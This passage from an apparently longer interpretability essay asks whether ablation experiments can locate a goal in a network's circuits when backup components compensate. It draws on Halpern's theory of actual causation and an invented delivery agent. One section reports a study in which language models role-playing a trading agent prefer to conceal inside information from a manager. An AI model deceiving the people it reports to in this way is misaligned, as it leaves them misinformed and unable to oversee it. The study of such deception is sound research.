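There were 100 requests. Jalal-Kamali calculated the direction from one half and tested it on the other, then swapped the halves.

| | Intact | Direction removed | Random direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First test half | 21/50 | 9/50 | 19/50 |
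| Second test half | 23/50 | 5/50 | 23/50 |

Removing a random direction changed the wording of most responses but hardly affected the number of derails. The two halves also gave similar directions, with a cosine similarity of 0.82, where 1 would mean they were identical. The direction is therefore unlikely to be an accident of the chosen requests.

The ablation stops later layers from restoring the signal along $\hat{v}$, but they could still carry the same decision in another direction. The 9 and 5 derails that remained could be due to this, to an imperfect estimate of $\hat{v}$, or to a separate reason for asking a question.

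The experiment also does not measure how much of the signal later layers would have restored, which would require a second ablation at layer 40 alone. If derails fell less with that ablation, later layers might have rewritten the signal. The difference could also arise because removing the direction at all 80 layers removes whatever the layers before 40 had written.

Even a complete removal would not have located a goal, because a model might ask for clarification to be helpful, to avoid an unpleasant task, or because a request is ambiguous. Ambiguity probably explains part of the result, since a much smaller model that had not produced any of the responses contained enough information to predict them with 72% accuracy, compared with 87% for Llama 3.3 70B. The direction may partly represent how unclear a request is, much as the cheese vector represents where the cheese is.

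### What was free to compensate

The table lists the attempts to replace or remove a signal. In one of them, Sen Sharma and colleagues found that cutting off 122 heads in a coding model had little effect, while cutting off 250 had a large one. The last column shows which parts of the network could still have carried or restored the signal.

| Intervention | What the signal represents | What could still carry or restore it |
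|---|---|---|
| Mini and colleagues: 11 channels | Position of the cheese | Other channels and later layers |
| Mini and colleagues: cheese vector | Presence and position of the cheese | Nothing at the starting square |
| Beckmann and colleagues: compass at one layer | Direction to the destination | Later layers and signals outside the plane |
| *When Goals Leak Across Relationships*: saved values | A client's stated goal | Layers outside 12–20 |
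| GPT-OSS-20B: one layer | Position of the goal or agent | All other layers |
| Grant and colleagues: 20 dimensions | Identity of the task | The other 1,004 dimensions |
| Sen Sharma and colleagues: 122 heads | Next sub-goal | Other heads |
| Jalal-Kamali: one direction at all layers | Tendency to ask for clarification | Other directions |

Only the cheese-vector intervention ruled out repair by later layers while letting those layers run normally. It did this by replacing all of one layer's information about the cheese. Jalal-Kamali blocked one route to a behaviour. Sen Sharma and colleagues came closest to ablating a goal circuit jointly, but the extra heads may have carried the sub-goal from the start.

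None of these eight experiments compared the same ablation with the suspected compensators free and with them frozen, so none measured how much self-repair occurred. Nor did any repeat the circuit search after removing the first circuit, as Punzo and colleagues did for animacy. The networks may still have compensated. For example, the taxi network's later layers may have restored much of the lost information about direction or none of it, and an arrival rate of 23% is compatible with both.

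The taxi model would be a good place to test this, because its compass is already known to affect its route and Beckmann and colleagues have published their code. An experimenter could remove the compass at layer 18 and every later layer, then compare the arrival rate with the rate after the single removal. If far fewer taxis arrived, the later layers had probably been rebuilding the compass. If the rate stayed near 23%, chance or a signal outside the plane would be the more likely explanation.

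## If a backup can take over, where is the goal?

Suppose an experimenter ablates circuit C, the model keeps pursuing its goal, and further tests confirm that a backup has taken over. It may still be unclear whether the goal was in C, because "the goal was in C" can mean at least four things.

### Four claims about location

| Claim | Meaning | After a proven backup |
|---|---|---|
| C produces the behaviour | C's activity brings the behaviour about in the intact model | Still stands |
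| The behaviour needs C | Without C, the behaviour stops | False |
| Only C can produce the behaviour | No other part could produce it under any conditions | False |
| Removing C removes the goal | Without C, the model no longer has the goal | False if the backup restores the goal, open if it restores only the behaviour |

A behaviour can need component C even if another component could produce it. The other component might respond only to a signal that ablating C doesn't trigger, so the behaviour would stop until an experimenter activated that component artificially. If a backup takes over by itself when C is ablated, the behaviour doesn't need C, and C isn't the only component that can produce it.

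Backups often compensate only partly for the loss of C, so the behaviour still depends on C to some extent. Without its name movers, for example, GPT-2 Small usually still chose the same name, but by a smaller margin.

Whether ablating C removes the goal depends on what the backup restores. Suppose C steers a robot arm towards a cup wherever the cup is, while the backup only repeats the arm's usual movement. If every test puts the cup in its usual place, the arm reaches it with or without C. A test with the cup somewhere else would show that, without C, the arm still makes its usual movement but no longer steers towards the cup.

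### A cause with a waiting substitute

In discussing the hydra effect, McGrath and colleagues similarly asked whether an output should be attributed to the layer that produces it in the intact network or to the circuits that compensate after an ablation. They suggested that help might come from the theory of actual causation, which deals with what caused a particular event, such as one fire, rather than what causes fires in general.

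The simplest account of actual causation is the but-for test used by lawyers, under which A caused B if B would not have happened without A. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, discusses a well-known counterexample. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock gets there first and shatters it. Billy's throw is also accurate, so the bottle would have shattered even if Suzy hadn't thrown. Under this test, Suzy's throw is not a cause, even though her rock broke the bottle.

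The test fails because it compares what happened with a situation in which Billy's rock is free to hit the bottle. The comparison correctly shows that the outcome didn't depend on Suzy, but it doesn't show whose rock broke the bottle.

Halpern's solution is to hold some facts fixed. An event $X=x$, which may combine several smaller events, is an actual cause of an outcome $\varphi$ if:

1. $X=x$ and $\varphi$ both happened.
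2. There is a set of other variables $W$, possibly empty, such that $\varphi$ would not have happened if $X$ had taken some other value $x'$ while $W$ kept its actual values $w$.
3. No smaller part of $X=x$ meets conditions 1 and 2.

In symbols, condition 2 is

$$[X \leftarrow x',\; W \leftarrow w]\;\neg\varphi$$

Billy's rock did not hit the intact bottle. If we hold that fact fixed and remove Suzy's throw, the bottle survives, so her throw is a cause. Billy's throw is not a cause, because the bottle shatters without it whichever facts we hold fixed. *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* (2017) calls Billy only the "back-up" cause.

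Holding facts fixed lets us study causation along a single path, although *Causality Without Causal Models* (2025) acknowledges that doing so seems somewhat ad hoc at first. If everything off the path keeps its actual value, only an influence along the path can change the outcome.

### The same analysis for a goal

Consider an invented agent with instructions to take a parcel to the kitchen. An early signal, I, represents the destination. Component P reads I and steers the agent there. Component Q can do the same but stays silent while P is active. If 1 means active and D is 1 when the agent heads for the kitchen, then

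$$P = I, \qquad Q = I \land \neg P, \qquad D = P \lor Q$$

| Run | I | P | Q | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| P ablated | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| P ablated, Q frozen | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Q ablated | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| I ablated | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

P fails the but-for test, because the agent still heads for the kitchen without it. But P is an actual cause under Halpern's definition, because the agent stops when P is ablated and Q is held at its actual value of 0. This is what freezing Q does, so the definition gives a reason to treat a frozen run as evidence of what P does in the intact agent.

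The result would be different if P and Q were both active in the intact run. Freezing Q would keep it active, and the agent would still reach the kitchen without P. P and Q would be a cause only together. Halpern's definition gives the same result for a forest fire that lightning and a dropped match could each have started alone.

*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) classifies backup heads and the hydra effect as preemption, the philosophers' term for cases like Suzy and Billy's. Mueller notes that researchers had not yet found a case like the forest fire in large language models. Backups can fall between the two, since those in GPT-2 Small already contribute a little in the intact model.

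To tell P from Q, the experimenter also has to record the right variables. *Actual causation and the art of modeling* (2011) explains that a model of preemption needs a variable whose value depends on which cause produced the effect. If the experimenter recorded only which components were enabled and whether the agent reached the kitchen, P and Q would look the same. Their activations in the intact run show which one was working.

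Halpern also describes a case in which holding facts fixed gives an odd answer. A bodyguard puts an antidote in someone's coffee, and an assassin adds poison only because the antidote is there. The victim survives. If we hold the poison fixed, the victim would have died without the antidote, so the antidote counts as a cause of survival. This seems wrong, because the assassin would not have added the poison without the antidote.

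Freezing an eraser creates the same problem, because the eraser normally cancels P's output only while P is active. Halpern's answer is to disregard abnormal situations, such as the assassin adding poison when there is no antidote. That doesn't help much here, because every frozen run is abnormal in this way, including runs that correctly reveal a backup. Ablating both components helps more, because it can distinguish a backup from an eraser.

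### Where the delivery agent's goal could be

Halpern's definition supports locating the goal in P, because P directed the agent in the intact run and Q did nothing. A good test is to replace P's signal for the kitchen with its signal for the office while leaving Q free to respond. If the agent goes to the office, P sets the destination even when a backup is available. If the agent still goes to the kitchen, something else can override P. The main objection to locating the goal this way is that it moves from P to Q when an experimenter ablates P, even though the agent is still trying to do the same thing.

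Disabling either P or Q alone does not stop the agent, so someone who wants to stop it has a reason to locate the goal in both together. This view would gain support if ablating both stopped deliveries to the kitchen but not to other places, and if changing Q's signal after P was ablated changed the destination. But Q may be a general-purpose component that passes on whatever P fails to pass on, in which case it contains the goal only in the sense that it can transmit it.

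A third option is that the goal is in the earlier signal, I. P and Q steer the agent to the same place because they both read I, and ablating I alone stops the agent without freezing anything. Rushing and Nanda's iterative inference hypothesis explains the name movers and their backups in a similar way. To test this view, an experimenter could change I from the kitchen to the office. The agent should then go to the office whether or not P has been ablated.

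The experimenter has to test I's effect on the agent's behaviour directly. Showing that I affects P and that P affects the behaviour isn't enough. Mueller gives the example of a hiker who ducks because a boulder is falling and survives because of ducking, but who would also have survived if the boulder had never fallen.

A real network may not have a compact signal like I. Mueller sees no reason to expect that all the relevant information passes through a single neuron, head or other interpretable unit. It does pass through the whole residual stream, but that is usually too coarse to interpret. Subtracting the cheese vector from a whole layer of the maze network was too coarse in the same way.

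Even if I exists, it may represent the instruction instead of the goal. A goal signal should be similar for differently worded instructions to go to the kitchen. It should also change if the agent learns that the delivery has been cancelled, even though the instruction is still in the prompt.

Finally, the goal might be a disposition of the whole network, with no location in any part. This fits Shah and colleagues' definition, which requires no internal representation of a goal, and it explains why the goal seems to persist when Q takes over from P. But almost any result is compatible with this view unless its defenders make a prediction. They could predict that no small set of components affects the goal much more than a random set of the same size, and that removing more and more components weakens the goal gradually. A small edit that redirected the agent without harming its abilities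 would then be evidence against the view.

These answers can be compatible. In the invented agent, P normally does the steering, disabling P and Q together stops the steering, and both depend on I. Experiments can show that a network has this structure, but not which of these facts "the goal is in C" should refer to. P matters most for explaining a normal run, P and Q together for disabling the goal through the components that steer, and I for changing the goal.

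### Enlarging the circuit after every failure

Locating the goal in P and Q together could make the localization hypothesis impossible to refute. If the behaviour survives the removal of both, a defender could add R, then S, and so on, until the hypothesis is only that any goal the model has is somewhere in the network, which nobody doubts.

Long before that, the defender would have too many options. GPT-2 Small has 141 attention heads besides the name movers, and there are about 3 trillion ways to choose eight of them. Someone who chose after seeing the results could probably find eight whose removal stopped almost any behaviour.

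But a defender can avoid this by making a small, specific enlargement and predicting its effects in advance. Gong and colleagues came close to this when they added eight heads, about 6% of the total, to the circuit for indirect object identification. They chose the heads by a rule that did not rely on the list of known backups. The enlarged circuit could have turned out no more complete than one with eight random heads, but it was more complete.

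Someone who claims that Q is a backup for P could also make a numerical prediction of Q's response at a dose not yet tried, as Ahmad and colleagues did for their counterweights, and then test that prediction.

Adding a backup to the circuit changes the hypothesis, even when the addition is justified. If the behaviour survives without C, it does not need C. The claim that it needs either C or Q is new, and the failed test that led to this claim is not evidence for it. Whoever defends the new claim should test it on new inputs and decide beforehand how large the circuit may become. The name movers and their documented backups would fail a strict version of this test, because removing all of them still left about half the margin.

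### When different circuits are one mechanism

There may be no single correct circuit to find, even before any ablation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network was small enough for them to test every possible circuit, and they found 85 that each reproduced its behaviour perfectly on their own. On average, each circuit could be consistently interpreted as a set of logic gates in about 536 ways.

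They also searched in the opposite direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR and looking for parts of the network that might implement them. They found 159 ways to match an algorithm to parts of the network, all of which perfectly predicted the effects of interventions. Most of the explanations from the two searches were incompatible, because they attributed different algorithms to the network or placed the same algorithm in different parts of it.

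In further experiments, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons. Training one network on several logic gates reduced the number, at least up to four gates. Large language models perform many tasks, so they may allow fewer interpretations than their size alone would suggest, but nobody can check every circuit in one.

Showing that a circuit can produce goal-directed behaviour by itself is therefore weak evidence that the goal is there and not elsewhere. Méloux and colleagues suggest that several explanations may be acceptable if each one helps people predict or control the network. That standard is hard to meet when the aim is to remove a goal, because disabling one sufficient circuit may leave another working unless the experimenter has disabled a component that both share.

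Different circuits can also be versions of a single mechanism. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* compares 75 circuits for copying a repeated sequence in five Pythia models. The researchers searched for circuits using tokens at several frequency levels, from common to rare. In the largest model, circuits for different levels shared on average only 37% of their combined connections. But two searches at the same level gave circuits that shared only 38%, so the low overlap between levels isn't good evidence of different mechanisms.

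The researchers then tested whether the differences affected what the circuits did. Connections found at only one level also improved performance at other levels, by 81% to 97% as much as at their own. In every model except the smallest, the connections found in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. When the researchers replaced a model's activations on one prompt with those from a prompt at another level, the output followed the second prompt at least 94% of the time, again excluding the smallest model.

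To check that these methods could detect real differences, the researchers trained small transformers to follow two rules using different groups of components. The methods distinguished the two circuits. The copying result is still limited to a narrow task, and the researchers did not look for differences between token positions or between features within a component.

An experimenter could use similar tests on P and Q. If later components respond the same way to signals from P and Q, and those signals change the same way when the destination changes, then P and Q are two pathways for one mechanism. It then matters less which of them contains the goal. If P steers the agent to the kitchen wherever the kitchen is, while Q only reproduces the usual route, they are different mechanisms that happen to produce the same behavior on the test.

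### Whose goal the circuit serves

An experimenter who has found every component that produces a behaviour may still not know whose objective the behaviour serves. Shkolnikov (2026) argues this about deception in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*. Two open models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, played a trading agent that had received inside information and had to report to a manager. Shkolnikov measured how strongly each model preferred the answer that concealed this information.

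The preference was 33 percentage points stronger in Gemma and 13 points stronger in Qwen when the manager did not already know about the tip, so it depended partly on whether the answer could mislead someone. This is better evidence of a mechanism for deception than a false answer alone, which could be an error or due to random sampling.

But it doesn't show that the objective belonged to the model. In another experiment, Shkolnikov compared prompts that gave the agent a reason to conceal the tip with prompts that also told it to do so. The instruction increased the preference for concealment by a further 48 points in Gemma and 24 in Qwen. Much of the strategy therefore came from the prompt, and the models may have learned the rest from their training data.

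Shkolnikov concludes that no existing experiment establishes that a deceptive objective is the model's own. This standard may be too strict, since everything a trained network does comes from its training and its inputs. An easier test would be whether the objective persists when the prompt no longer supplies it. An experimenter could delete the delivery agent's instruction and check whether I still represents the kitchen.

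### Disabling a circuit and testing the model

If a developer disables C and sees no unwanted behaviour on a test set, the model may still have the goal, because the test set may not contain the inputs that activate a backup. If the behaviour never appears on 300 randomly chosen prompts, the developer can be 95% confident that it would appear on less than about 1% of similar prompts. But this estimate doesn't cover kinds of prompt that were missing from the test.

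The model may also have kept the goal but lost an ability it needs to pursue it. If the delivery agent no longer goes to the kitchen, the ablation may have removed its knowledge of where the kitchen is. The developer could give it directions and see whether it starts making deliveries again.

The opposite mistake is to conclude that a circuit was the wrong one because the behaviour survives its ablation. P steers the delivery agent to the kitchen on every normal run, yet ablating P does not stop the agent. The result would be the same if P did nothing, so the experimenter needs to freeze Q, or change the destination in P's signal, before ruling P out.
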